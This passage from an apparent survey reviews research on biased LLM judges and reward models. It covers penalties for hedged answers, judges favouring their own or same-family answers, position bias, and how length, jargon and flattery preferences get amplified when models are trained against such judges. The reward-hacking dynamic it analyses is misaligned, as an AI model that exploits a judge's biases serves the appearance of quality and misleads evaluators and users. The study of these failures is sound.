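*One Bias After Another* (2026) found the same kind of bias in other reward models, whose accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained an expression of uncertainty. The researchers' correction uses a direction in the model's internal representations that separates hedged from direct answers with the same content. It reduced the bias in every model they tested, but it also made the models favour hedged answers more in general, by an amount that depended on how uncertain the model was about the question.

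### Tone, checking and usefulness

People may miss errors in confident answers because they take the tone as evidence of knowledge, or because they don't check the facts. They may also prefer direct answers because these are more useful. All three explanations could be true at once, but some experiments help separate them.

Zhou and colleagues isolated the effect of confident wording in a trivia game about obscure capital cities. Twenty-five participants saw only the opening of a chatbot's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They relied on nearly 90% of openings that expressed certainty, and about as often on plain ones, but chose to look up the answer for about 90% of hedged ones. Because the openings didn't name a city, participants had no content to check or prefer and must have been responding to tone.

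Relying on tone can be reasonable. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to express their confidence on exam questions, 53% of confidently worded answers were correct, compared with 32% of hedged ones. But a rater who checked the confident answers could have done better, since nearly half were wrong.

Hosking and colleagues instructed crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The crowdworkers earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two answers. They seem unlikely to have checked thoroughly in that time. Crowdworkers also marked an answer as less factual when the researchers had swapped it in from a different prompt, which suggests that a poor overall impression affected their error marks.

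When answers are easy to check, people seem to pay little attention to tone. Lee and colleagues gave nine people questions, answers and a reference answer, and asked whether each answer was correct. Accuracy was 87.3% both for plain answers and for those with words expressing certainty, and 87.0% for hedged ones. These results rule out a large bias but not a mild one, because the study used only 100 questions and because a rater who rejects more answers will reject more correct ones and more incorrect ones, which partly cancel out in overall accuracy.

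Usefulness can explain why people prefer a plain right answer to a hedged one, and that preference is reasonable if they know the answer is right. It doesn't explain why they would miss factual errors, or why LLM judges asked only which answer was correct would penalise hedges. When an answer is wrong, a hedge may also be more useful than confident wording, because it prompts the reader to check.

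A better test with people would show them the same answers with and without hedges, give half of them the correct answer for reference, and ask separately which answer is correct and which they prefer. If having the reference removed the effect of hedging on judgements of correctness but not on preference, usefulness would be the most likely explanation for the remaining effect.

### References, fact-checking and experts

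Giving human raters a reference answer is the most promising remedy when a question has a known answer. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a pairwise protocol in which raters see the reference beside the two answers, put correctness first and may declare a tie. They consider length, fluency and formatting only if the answers are otherwise equal.

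References helped LLM judges less. When Lee and colleagues gave the judges a reference, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers if they were unhedged but only 73.7% if they were hedged. Llama 3 8B's rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. Lee and colleagues describe GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that favoured hedged answers, but they appear to have swapped its results for right and wrong answers in their main table. In the appendix, GPT-4 Turbo's acceptance rate for correct answers fell from 91.7% to 88.5% when they were hedged.

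Warning the judges that such phrases "may be deceiving", or having them reason before the verdict, also reduced the effect without eliminating it.

Telling human raters to search is not enough when they have no reference. They also need time, and paying them by the hour would remove the incentive to rush. A language model could help them find evidence, but Hosking and colleagues cite a study from the same year by Si and colleagues, in which people could rely too much on a model's explanations when these were convincing but wrong. A tool that shows the original sources may be safer than one that only explains its conclusion.

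Asking raters about errors before overall quality might also help. Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings correlated more strongly with error marks when the same people gave both, and took this as a sign that looking for errors had influenced the ratings. But a rater's general impression could affect both answers, so the stronger correlation doesn't show that the ratings became more accurate.

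Expert raters matter most where a mistake is hard to recognise. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes how language models performed on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. A non-expert could have mistaken some of GPT-4.1's work for a professional document, but the examining committee found "cardinal errors" in the models' legal reasoning. An LLM judge's grades differed substantially from the committee's.

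Careful checking can catch factual errors without specialist knowledge, though. The "experts" in Hosking and colleagues' study were the researchers themselves, marking product descriptions and how-to guides, and they found several times as many factual errors as the crowdworkers. For everyday material like this, giving ordinary raters more time may be a cheaper first step than hiring specialists.

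## Judges and their own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers beyond their quality. Showing each pair in both orders does not correct this, just as it does not correct biases related to length and formatting. Family preference is the same tendency towards answers from related models, usually those of the same developer.

### Recognition or familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that language models favour their own text partly because they can recognise it. They gave a model two summaries of a news article, one of them its own. In one test they asked the model which summary it had written, and in another they asked which it preferred. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries more often than expected by chance and also tended to prefer them.

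To see whether self-recognition and self-preference were linked, they fine-tuned models (trained them further) to identify their own summaries. The better a model became at this, the more strongly it preferred its own work, and the relationship was roughly linear.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) suggested a different explanation, that judges favour text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probabilities to the tokens in a text. If the typical token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and at 0.25 it is 4. A model's own text usually has a low perplexity for that model, because the model generated it by choosing tokens to which it gave high probabilities.

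One study compared LLM judges with human voters on the same answers. The LLM judges rated low-perplexity (more predictable) answers more highly than people did, whether or not the judge had written them. A judge could therefore favour its own answers without recognising them. The evidence is correlational, though, and predictable text may have other qualities that LLM judges score higher than people do.

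Neither account rules out the possibility that a strong model's answers deserve to win. Comparing the judge's choices with an answer key or human votes helps, but a judge may also choose its own worse answer because it can't tell which answer is better. Suppose a judge's own answer is better on 70 questions out of 100, and the judge chooses it on 65 of those 70 and on 15 of the other 30. It has chosen its own answer 80 times, 10 more than it should have, which looks like self-preference. But the judge answered those 30 questions wrong, perhaps because it doesn't know the subject. If it was guessing, it would have chosen another model's wrong answer just as often.

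### A judge's own mistakes and other models' mistakes

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a pairwise test for self-preference. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference model's, and recorded the probability that the judge voted for its own answer. Then they replaced that answer with another model's, also worse than the reference, and recorded the probability that the judge voted for the replacement. Ignorance of the subject should affect both votes equally, so the difference between the two probabilities is a better measure of self-preference than the first probability alone.

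The test used 16 models and nine datasets. The table shows six of the 54 combinations of judge and task. Its second column is calculated from the other two.

| Judge and task | Chose its own worse answer | Chose another model's worse answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
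| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, so the answer key shows which answers are wrong. A panel of three other LLMs decided which AlpacaEval answer was worse, and GPT-5 decided which news summary was worse.

Self-preference remained statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that only 10.4% of measured self-preference exceeds the baseline, but this figure understates the bias in some judges. It is the surplus as a share of all votes for the judge's own bad answers, including those that an ignorant but impartial judge would cast. The average also includes judges that disfavoured their own answers. Qwen2.5 72B's surplus is 19 points, which is less than a third of its raw rate but could easily decide a close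 comparison.

The surplus also grew with size in the Qwen2.5 models. On MMLU it rose steadily from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 19.3 for the 72-billion-parameter model. On AlpacaEval the three smallest models had no surplus, and the 32-billion-parameter model had a surplus of 11.9 points.

The negative result for GPT-4 comes from a rerun of the summary task that Panickssery and colleagues used. GPT-4 was much less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's. This weakens the original finding without overturning it, because the rerun covers only the 104 summaries that GPT-5 judged worse than the alternative, while the original study covered all the summaries.

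The method also assumes that the two bad answers are about equally bad. Results were similar when the test included only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, which is reassuring for multiple-choice questions. The assumption is less safe for summaries, because one inferior summary can be nearly as good as the reference and another far worse.

### The same answer before different judges

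Another way to control for answer quality is to compare how different judges rate the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order and without the models' names. The study collected rankings rather than pairwise judgements, but each ranking implies a choice between any two answers.

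For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven models. The ranks in the table are derived from their published results, and 1 is the highest rank.

| Judge | Place it gave its own answers | Place other judges gave them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
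| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Moving up one place in a list of eight means beating one more of the seven competitors, so the difference is equivalent to about 17 percentage points of win rate.

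A simple count of wins would have been misleading. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges ranked that answer about second, so it could gain only about one place. Its score of 0.97 is therefore almost as high as possible and doesn't show that Opus is less biased than the GPT models. The two Qwen models usually ranked their own answers near the bottom, but slightly higher than the other judges did.

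The comparison slightly overstates the bias, because the other judges favour their own answers too. If every judge moves its own answer up by 1.07 places, the other seven answers fall by 0.15 places on average, so the measured difference is 1.22 places.

Ansari and colleagues also compared the scores that judges gave for accuracy, completeness and three other criteria, each from 0 to 5. The scores gave different results from the rankings. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did, but ranked them 2.2 places higher. A strict judge gives lower scores to every answer, including its own, so a difference in raw scores reflects both strictness and self-preference. Rankings avoid this problem because every judge has the same eight places to fill.

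A second experiment used simulated consultations with patients, where the average difference was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. Judges ranked Qwen 3.5 122B first after two turns of conversation and last after eight. Its win rate in its own judgements fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, but at both lengths it ranked itself higher than the other judges did.

Holding the answer fixed controls for its quality but not for differences in the judges' taste. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol gives more weight than the other judges to naming the relevant clinical guideline, and does so in its own answers. It would then rank those answers highly even if it did not favour them for being its own. Whether this counts as bias depends on whether physicians agree with Sol or with the other seven judges, and the physicians' review was incomplete when the study appeared.

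#### Judges and answers from four families

Awuni and colleagues applied the same idea to pairs. Their judges came from four families of open-weight models, and each judge compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders. No judge saw its own answers, so the study measures only family preference. The table shows the share of support each family's answers received, where a tie or a pair of conflicting verdicts counts as half.

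| Answers from | Same-family judge | Average of the other three judges | Reported lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mixes bias with answer quality. By this measure, the Qwen judge favours its own family by 16 points (62.0% against an average of 46.0% for the others), while the Yi judge appears to have no bias (49.7% against 50.1%). Qwen's answers, however, were the strongest in the panel and Yi's the weakest. When different judges are compared on the same answers, as in the table, the two families have the same lift.

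The average lift was 6.7 points. Controlling for the human labels described earlier did not reduce it, so it is unlikely that same-family judges were simply better at spotting good answers. As in the medical study, each judge favors its own family and so gives less support to the others. With only four families, this reduced support accounts for a quarter of the measured lift.

Swapping the order of the answers didn't remove the preference, and it hid some of it because the many conflicting verdicts counted as even splits. On the pairs where the verdict stayed the same, the lift was 21.1 points. Those pairs are a selected set in which steadier judges are over-represented, so the figure isn't an estimate of the true bias.

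The experiment also tested the familiarity account. Same-family answers were much more predictable to the judge, with a typical token probability of 0.50, compared with 0.25 for other families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their regression, the family effect fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 on the log-odds scale, but remained significant. Predictability may not have caused the preference, because models with similar training could both predict each other's wording and judge answers by similar standards. Settling this would require varying how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

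### Do more capable judges favour themselves more?

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of equally good answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every model's answers to 100 AlpacaEval instructions on a scale from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model then compared its own answers with their equals, seeing each pair in both orders.

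The researchers counted how often a model chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a designated answer both times when other models had written both answers. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, giving a self-preference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite bias, choosing its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, 22.9 points below its baseline.

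Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three showed no reliable difference. Capability did not predict which group a model fell into. Of the thirteen models that picked the better answer in at least 80% of clear-cut pairs, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four disfavoured them by more than 8 points, and three were in between.

Yang and colleagues' results give little support for their claim that stronger models often have more self-preference. Across the 20 models, their figures give a correlation of about 0.17 between accuracy on clear-cut pairs and self-preference, which is too weak to distinguish from zero in such a small group. The upward trend in the Qwen2.5 models may still be real, because models in one family differ mainly in size, whereas these 20 also differ in training and style.

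#### What the baseline leaves in

The baseline cannot remove general preferences, such as a liking for long answers, although that is its purpose. Which outside answer is designated is arbitrary, so a judge whose verdicts never depend on order should choose the designated one about half the time, whatever its preferences. A judge that always prefers the longer answer and always writes the longest answer itself would choose its own answer in 100% of pairs, against a baseline of 50%, and so appear to have a self-preference of 50 points. LongCat's high score and Claude's low one may therefore partly reflect the style of their answers, to which other judges would have reacted in the same way.

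Position bias also affects the scores. Llama 3.2 3B chose the designated answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time, so it hardly ever chose either answer consistently. Its self-preference score of about zero therefore doesn't show how it judges its own answers.

Using GPT-5 and Gemini to decide which answers are equal could also bias the test. The researchers say they avoided testing models from the same families as these two judges, but two of the 20 models are Gemma models, which, like Gemini, are made by Google. If Gemini overrates Gemma's answers, the answers it judges equal to Gemma's are really better, and the test will underestimate how much Gemma favours itself.

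### Labels without a writing style

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections of story ingredients instead of written answers, because style, quality and authorship are hard to separate in writing. They gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence ingredients, such as events and characters, and repeatedly asked each model to choose the 20 that would work best together. The same models then scored each selection separately, from 1 to 7, for originality, coherence and two other qualities, so this experiment contains no pairwise judgements.

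The models differed recognisably in what they selected. A simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. But all the selections came from the same set of sentences, so none contained a model's own wording.

Without labels, the raw difference between a judge's average score for its own selections and for others' ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B. Much of this reflected the quality of the selections. For example, nearly every judge gave Kimi's selections some of the highest scores. A regression that allowed for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge put the average self-preference at +0.181 points. Leaving out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 reduced it to +0.003.

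Chae and colleagues excluded these two judges because both gave almost everything similar scores. Such a judge can appear to favour itself. If the other judges rate its selections poorly, the regression predicts low scores from it too, so its usual score looks like favouritism.

Individual judges can be biased even when the average effect is near zero. When the researchers let the effect vary between judges, its standard deviation was 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the quality being scored. Some judges may favour their own selections while others mark them down, as the models in Yang and colleagues' study did.

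#### True and false labels

In a second experiment, the judges scored selections labelled either as their own or as another language model's. The labels were true half the time. The researchers paired each judge's own selections with others that it had scored about equally without labels.

| | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own selections | 4.92 | 4.50 |
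| Other models' selections | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Selections scored 0.43 points higher on average when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as someone else's. This is strong evidence that the label affects scores, because the selections were identical. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered those of selections labelled as someone else's. GPT-5.5 only lowered the scores of selections labelled as someone else's, and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised the scores of those labelled as its own. The true source made almost no difference, partly because the judge had already given the paired selections similar scores.

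The effect was smaller for research proposals, which the judges scored from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.196 points and novelty scores by 0.244, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.116.

In the medical study, by contrast, showing the models' names slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same 200 questions. One possible reason is that a judge may not connect a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" with itself, whereas the label "your own selection" explicitly identifies the answer as its own. Real names also carry reputations. Chae and colleagues cite an experiment with three commercial judges in which the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them.

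They also argue that their unlabelled results are evidence against the familiarity account, because a judge should find its own characteristic selections the most familiar. But Wataoka and colleagues' account is about how predictable the wording is, and the wording here came from a shared list. If judges respond mainly to familiar prose, we'd expect them to show no self-preference on average, as they did here.

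### Why two families are not enough

Analysts can account for position and length by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model. Liu and colleagues, whose model of position bias appeared earlier, prove that adding a term for family preference fails when the analyst has only ordinary verdicts and all the judges and candidates come from two families.

In two hypothetical scenarios, families A and B each supply one candidate and one judge, and position and length have no effect. In the first, the candidates are equally good and neither judge has a family preference, so both judges choose A's answer half the time. In the second, A's answer is better by 1 on the log-odds scale, but the judge from family A disfavours its own family by 1 and the judge from family B favours its own by 1. Each bias cancels A's advantage, so both judges again choose A's answer half the time.

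| Judge's family | Chance of choosing A if the candidates are equal | Chance of choosing A if A is better by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | σ(0) = 50% | σ(1 − 1) = 50% |
| B | σ(0) = 50% | σ(1 − 1) = 50% |
| C | σ(0) = 50% | σ(1) = 73% |

No number of verdicts from the first two judges can distinguish the scenarios, but verdicts from a judge in a third family can, because that judge is related to neither candidate.

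Analysts would not need the third judge if they assumed that both judges favour their own families equally. With a quality gap x and a family preference φ, the log-odds of choosing A would be x + φ for one judge and x − φ for the other. Their average would be the quality gap, just as it is when the two answers swap places. But this assumption excludes the second scenario without testing it, and judges can differ in both the direction and the strength of their bias.

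Using a third judge also assumes that it has no preference between families A and B. This could be false if its developer trained it on text from one of them. Awuni and colleagues cite a finding by Goel and colleagues that judges favour models that behave like them, so a judge from a different developer isn't necessarily independent.

In the data that Liu and colleagues analysed, family preference contributed little to predicting individual verdicts. Adding a family term alone reduced log loss from 0.6147 to 0.6123 on Chatbot Arena questions and left it almost unchanged on the other three datasets. This is weak evidence against a family preference because log loss changes little in response to small biases. A preference that shifted every verdict from a 50% chance to 56.7% would be large enough to reorder a close ranking, but accounting for it would reduce log loss by only about 0.009.

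### Choosing and combining judges

#### Hiding who wrote what

Removing labels is easy and prevents the effect that Chae and colleagues found. It matters most when a model reviews and improves its own draft, because the conversation may show who wrote it. But hiding names is not enough, because most of the self-preference in the medical study was present without them.

Evaluators could also disguise the style by having another model paraphrase every answer. Chae and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to put all the research proposals into a similar style. Paraphrasing may remove clues to authorship, but it can introduce errors or lose useful detail. It also gives every answer the style of the paraphrasing model, which may be more familiar to some judges than others.

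#### Prompts that break up the verdict

Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority verdict. They tested this on four models that strongly favoured their own answers and report that this bias fell by an average of 31.5%. Most of the reduction came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The bias of the other three fell by an average of 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall average.

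Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict was a less reliable way to reduce self-preference, and sometimes increased it in the same study. Roytburg and colleagues also found mixed results, with increases for Qwen models. Detailed criteria did not help in the medical study, where the average difference was 1.22 places with them and 1.26 on a smaller sample without them.

#### Outside judges and mixed panels

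The most direct remedy is to exclude any judge related to either candidate. In a ranking of four model families with one judge each, this leaves two judges for every pair, so each pair gets fewer verdicts. Because different pairs also have different judges, the analysis should allow for differences in judge sensitivity and position bias.

Keeping every judge in a mixed panel is simpler, but it reduces the bias without removing it. If one judge in four gives a candidate an extra 6.7 points, the panel's average still rises by about 1.7 points, which is more than the typical gap between adjacent models at the top of AlpacaEval. Giving each candidate family one judge cancels the effect only if all the judges favour their own families equally. In the four-family panel, Gemma gained more than twice as much from its own family's judge as Llama did, so part of its advantage would remain.

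Awuni and colleagues found that a panel with one judge from the same model family as one of the candidates reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of these changes may not come from family preference, since replacing any judge can alter a close vote. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed 2.2% to 13.4% of results.

Adding more judges also helps less if they make the same mistakes. Nine judges that all favor confident, heavily formatted answers will agree with each other, but their agreement isn't evidence that they are right. An evaluator can check for shared mistakes by comparing the panel's verdicts with human verdicts on a sample of pairs, particularly pairs on which related and unrelated judges disagree.

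#### Statistical adjustment

When every judge has assessed every candidate, the evaluator can estimate each judge's preference for answers from its own model family and subtract it. This keeps all the verdicts and can also correct for judges that disfavour their own family. It requires judges from at least three families, and enough shared comparisons to separate family preference from quality. It also treats the outside judges' average as the standard, so if a judge favours its own answers for a good reason that the others overlook, the adjustment will make the ranking worse.

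A panel's adjusted ranking may be fair even though the individual verdicts behind it remain biased. Developers who use those verdicts as preference data would still train models on the bias, so for that purpose it is safer to leave out related judges from the start.

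## How biased comparisons change the models trained on them

Position bias acts as noise in the training labels, provided that each answer is equally likely to come first. The trained model writes one answer at a time, so it can't learn to put its answer first. But it can learn to write longer answers, add headings or sound more certain, so presentation bias acts as a reward for whatever features the judge prefers.

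### Position bias as label noise

Suppose a labeller judges 60% of pairs on quality and picks the better answer in 80% of them. In the other 40% it simply picks the first slot. If the order is balanced, the first slot holds the better answer half the time, so the share of correct labels is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68%.

A reward model trained on these labels still scores the better answer higher, but by a smaller margin. In the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of 80% implies a score difference of 1.39, and 68% implies 0.75.

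Noisier labels also mean that the developer needs more of them. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analysed a version of DPO that corrects for a share ε of wrong labels. They prove that the gap between the trained model and the best possible one grows at most in proportion to

1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n),

where n is the number of pairs and d the number of trainable parameters. The first factor is 1.67 when 20% of labels are wrong and 2.78 when 32% are. To keep the bound the same, the developer needs (2.78/1.67)² ≈ 2.8 times as many pairs. This is an upper bound under simplifying assumptions, so a real training run may need more or less extra data than that.

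Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how wrong preference labels affect the models trained on them. They used DPO to train small models to summarise Reddit posts and to give helpful replies. They treated a larger reward model's labels as correct, then corrupted 5% to 50% of them. Below 30% wrong labels, ten more percentage points of error lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but did harm at 50%.

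Based on these results, an increase in wrong labels from 20% to 32% would do only moderate damage. The same position bias would do much more damage in data that were already poor, and Gao and colleagues cite error rates of 19% to 37% for crowd workers on MT-Bench.

Position bias causes more errors when the two answers are close in quality. One of the three kinds of noise in the experiment also put most of its errors on close pairs, and it did about as much harm as random errors at the same overall rate, so treating flips as random is a reasonable approximation here. Stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its training data, did not reduce the harm.

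### When one source always comes first

Position bias behaves like noise only if the order is balanced. Suppose the same labeller compares answers from source X, which always come first, with better answers from source Y, which always come second. X wins whenever the labeller picks by slot, and in 20% of the remaining cases:

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 52%.

If a worse source, X, wins most comparisons because its answers usually appear in the favoured slot, collecting more data in the same way only makes the error more certain. An ordinary reward model scores each answer separately and has no record of the slots. It can fit X's wins only through features of X's text, such as vocabulary or layout, so it learns to reward those features, and a model trained on its scores can then adopt them.

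*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a judge called RRM-7B scored 75.8 or 29.6 on an instruction-following test, depending on which fixed order the researchers used for the answers. The better answers were probably mostly in one slot. If they had been spread evenly over the two slots, a lean towards one slot would have helped on some pairs and hurt on others, and reversing every pair would have made little difference. The researchers randomised the order when they collected rewards for training.

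Another approach is to make the reward model less sensitive to order. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) describes a small language model whose developers rewarded each new answer for beating a reference answer. They trained the pairwise reward model with a penalty for changing its score difference when the two answers swapped places. If the reward model scores A above B by 1.5 when A comes first and by 0.5 when A comes second, the penalty is (1.5 − 0.5)² = 1.

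### Google's AI labellers

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, measured position bias in labellers whose verdicts they then used to train models. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and RLHF for the same procedure with human feedback. The labellers were three sizes of Google's PaLM 2, and each compared pairs of summaries in both orders. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

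| Labeller | Chose the same slot in both orders | Favoured slot, as a share of those cases | Net slot preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (largest) | 18% | First, 94% | 0.16 towards the first |
| PaLM 2 S | 21% | Second, 91% | 0.17 towards the second |
| PaLM 2 XS (smallest) | 56% | Second, 99% | 0.55 towards the second |

Lee and colleagues corrected for this by averaging the labeller's probabilities over the two orders and training the reward model on the averages. If the average is 60% for answer A, the reward model learns a score difference of about 0.4 in A's favour, whereas a single verdict would have been treated as an outright win for A or for B.

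Even the smallest labeller was useful. A reward model trained on its labels matched human preferences on 66.4% of held-out pairs, compared with 74.2% for the largest labeller. Yet human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, only slightly less than the 71% for the largest labeller. This is what we'd expect if position bias in balanced data is mostly noise. But measuring how much the averaging helped would also require training a model on labels from a single order.

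### How a liking for length grows in training

Averaging over both orders leaves presentation bias in the labels. If a labeller likes long answers, the reward model learns something close to

reward = quality + λ × length,

and more data of the same kind only makes its estimate of λ more precise.

Even a small λ can have a large effect. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight κ, for moving away from the starting model. Perfect optimization then multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward/κ) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the lengths of the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution and are unrelated to quality, this increases the average length by λ/κ standard deviations.

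A labeller who picks the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, when their lengths differ by one standard deviation, has a λ of 0.2. With κ at 0.1, the average answer becomes two standard deviations longer, which is longer than about 98% of the answers the model wrote before. In practice, answers eventually get worse as they get longer, which limits the growth. But the reward keeps rising until another standard deviation of length lowers quality by λ, so the model ends up writing answers that are longer than they should be.

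#### Three datasets

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT, which contains human comparisons of long answers to questions; Stack, which contains technical answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, in which a model wrote the preferred and rejected replies under different prompts, such as one asking for unhelpful output.

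| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the training data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

To calculate the last row, the researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall, but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. The 0.02 figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. In a run with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15.1%.

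The WebGPT data had the weakest preference for longer answers, but the reward model trained on it had the strongest. Singhal and colleagues attribute this to length being easy for reward models to learn. The models gave similar scores to the two answers in most training pairs. When the scores were far apart, the longer answer usually scored higher, even when that was wrong. If this explanation is right, position bias may also strengthen the preference for length, because the noise it adds could obscure subtler signs of quality and leave length as the easiest pattern to learn.

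The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the highest reward to answers of a target length. The resulting models beat the starting models in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, while models trained with the ordinary reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges were LLMs, which may have favoured long answers. But that can't be the whole explanation, because on WebGPT the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time, despite being longer than the trained model's answers. Training for length seems to have changed the answers in other ways too.

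Length also affected the human evaluations of Google's summaries. The starting model's summaries averaged 132 characters, compared with 164 after training on AI labels and 161 after training on human ones. When Lee and colleagues adjusted for length, the win rates against the starting model fell from 71% to 59% with AI labels and from 73% to 61% with human labels. So length accounted for more than half of each trained model's lead over 50%, although some of the added text may have been useful. On another dataset, neither kind of training brought a meaningful improvement after this adjustment.

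### From the training data to the reward model

To separate bias from good judgement, researchers can compare how reward models and people judge the same edited answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more like a list, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. The model then rewrote each altered answer to undo the change. The researchers compared these two rewritten versions so that both would carry any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored the same pairs. All four models were trained on the same public collection of preference data, which includes HelpSteer2.

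The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, but on only about 15% of those that tested lists, because people liked lists too.

Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and winning was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices than of people's. The difference in sign matters more, because the reward model favoured features that people mildly disliked.

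They then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer contained a list, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%. A reward model could learn to favour both features from such data.

However, the size of the imbalance doesn't predict the size of the problem. Lists had a larger imbalance than jargon but caused much less disagreement with people. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models exaggerate small patterns in their training data, as Singhal and colleagues found with length. A direct test would be to train a reward model on data with no imbalance in jargon and see whether its preference for jargon disappears.

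### Training directly against LLM judges

Some developers skip the reward model and have an LLM judge compare answers during training. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a method in which the judge compares every pair of answers to a prompt in both orders. Each answer's reward is the average of its scores.

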